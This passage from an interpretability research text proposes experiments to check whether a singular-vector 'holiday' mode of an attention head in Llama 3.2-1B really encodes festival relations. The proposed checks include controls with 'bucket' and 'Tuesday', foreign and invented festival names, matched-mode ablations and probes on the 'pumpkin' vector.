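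The query side needs a separate test, which could compare "pumpkin" in a sentence about carving and in one about soup, with the same mention of Halloween earlier in both. A projection on q_2 that is high for carving and low for soup would fit the claim that the mode responds to holiday-related uses. If the projection is high in both, q_2 may respond to the word "pumpkin", or to any word after "Halloween". Replacing "pumpkin" with "bucket" would help distinguish these two explanations.

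Comparing "Halloween" with an ordinary word such as "Tuesday", for both "pumpkin" and "bucket" as queries, would also show whether the mode responds to the pairing of "pumpkin" with "Halloween" or favors "Halloween" as a key whatever the query. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Cho and colleagues found that words with more specific meanings generally project more strongly onto the top key directions. If "Halloween" gains as much over "Tuesday" when the query is "bucket" as when it is "pumpkin", the mode draws attention to "Halloween" without relating it to pumpkins.

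If the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" and from "mistletoe" to "Christmas" in a text that mentions both holidays, and both query words have positive projections on q_2, then the rank-one limit implies that other modes help with the matching.

### Festivals in other words

A mode for festivals should respond to Diwali and Hanukkah as well as Christmas, to the Spanish *Navidad* and the German *Weihnachten*, and to descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the night when children in costumes ask their neighbours for sweets". The description should not mention October, because k_2 apparently responds to months too. An invented festival is a stricter test. After "The villagers call their midwinter feast Orlu", a high projection for a later "Orlu" could not come from a stored list of festival names.

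Other research gives some reason to expect success. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling a feature's top passages, then counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, only 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. But new texts about watermelons tend to contain the word "watermelon", so a feature that responds only to that word would usually pass. A test of the holiday mode therefore needs new texts that leave out the words in its top passages.

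If the foreign and invented names get most of the contribution that "Christmas" gets, measured relative to "Tuesday", a word list no longer explains the mode well. If only English names work, the mode encodes English holiday vocabulary. A mixed result would call for testing many festivals. Luger and colleagues found a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and they learned only by testing a range of years that it attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

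### The opposite pole and matched modes

Cho and colleagues' procedure treats each sign separately, so it should already have produced descriptions of −q_2 and −k_2. If these cover, say, programming terms, the published description fits only half of the mode, and the mode should lower the score of "Halloween" when the query is a programming term. If almost no tokens have large negative projections, the published description covers the mode's range in practice.

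Random mixtures of the head's own directions are an important baseline because the head's copying directions also have holiday descriptions. If the mixtures score as well as q_2 and k_2, the holiday topic is a property of the head as a whole, not of mode 2 specifically. A second comparison is possible because each key matrix in Llama 3.2-1B is shared by four heads. If the top key directions of the other three heads also have holiday descriptions, the perfect score of k_2 may reflect information that all four heads read through the shared key matrix.

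The ablation also needs matched modes for comparison. If removing them weakens attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" as much as removing the holiday mode does, the published maps are not evidence that the holiday mode has a special role. If removing the holiday mode has a larger effect across many festivals and little effect on unrelated pairs, that would be good evidence that the head depends on it for this relation.

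### From attention to the model's answers

Cho and colleagues also claim that the head changes what "pumpkin" represents. To test this, a researcher could continue the sentence "For Halloween, Ana bought a pumpkin" with "When she got home, she" and subtract the logit of "cooked" from the logit of "carved". If removing the mode lowers this difference, and removing matched modes does not, the model uses the mode to interpret "pumpkin". Replacing "Halloween" with "lunch" gives a control sentence, for which removing the mode should change the difference little.

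If the difference does not change, the mode may still guide attention as described. Later tokens can attend to "Halloween" directly, so the prediction may not depend on the information in the vector for "pumpkin". The researcher can test that vector with a probe trained on other words to separate festive contexts from ordinary ones. If removing the mode lowers the probe's festive score for the vector, the copying claim holds even though the prediction stays the same. If neither the score nor the prediction changes, the mode affects which tokens the head attends to in these sentences but does not give the vector for "pumpkin" a festive meaning.
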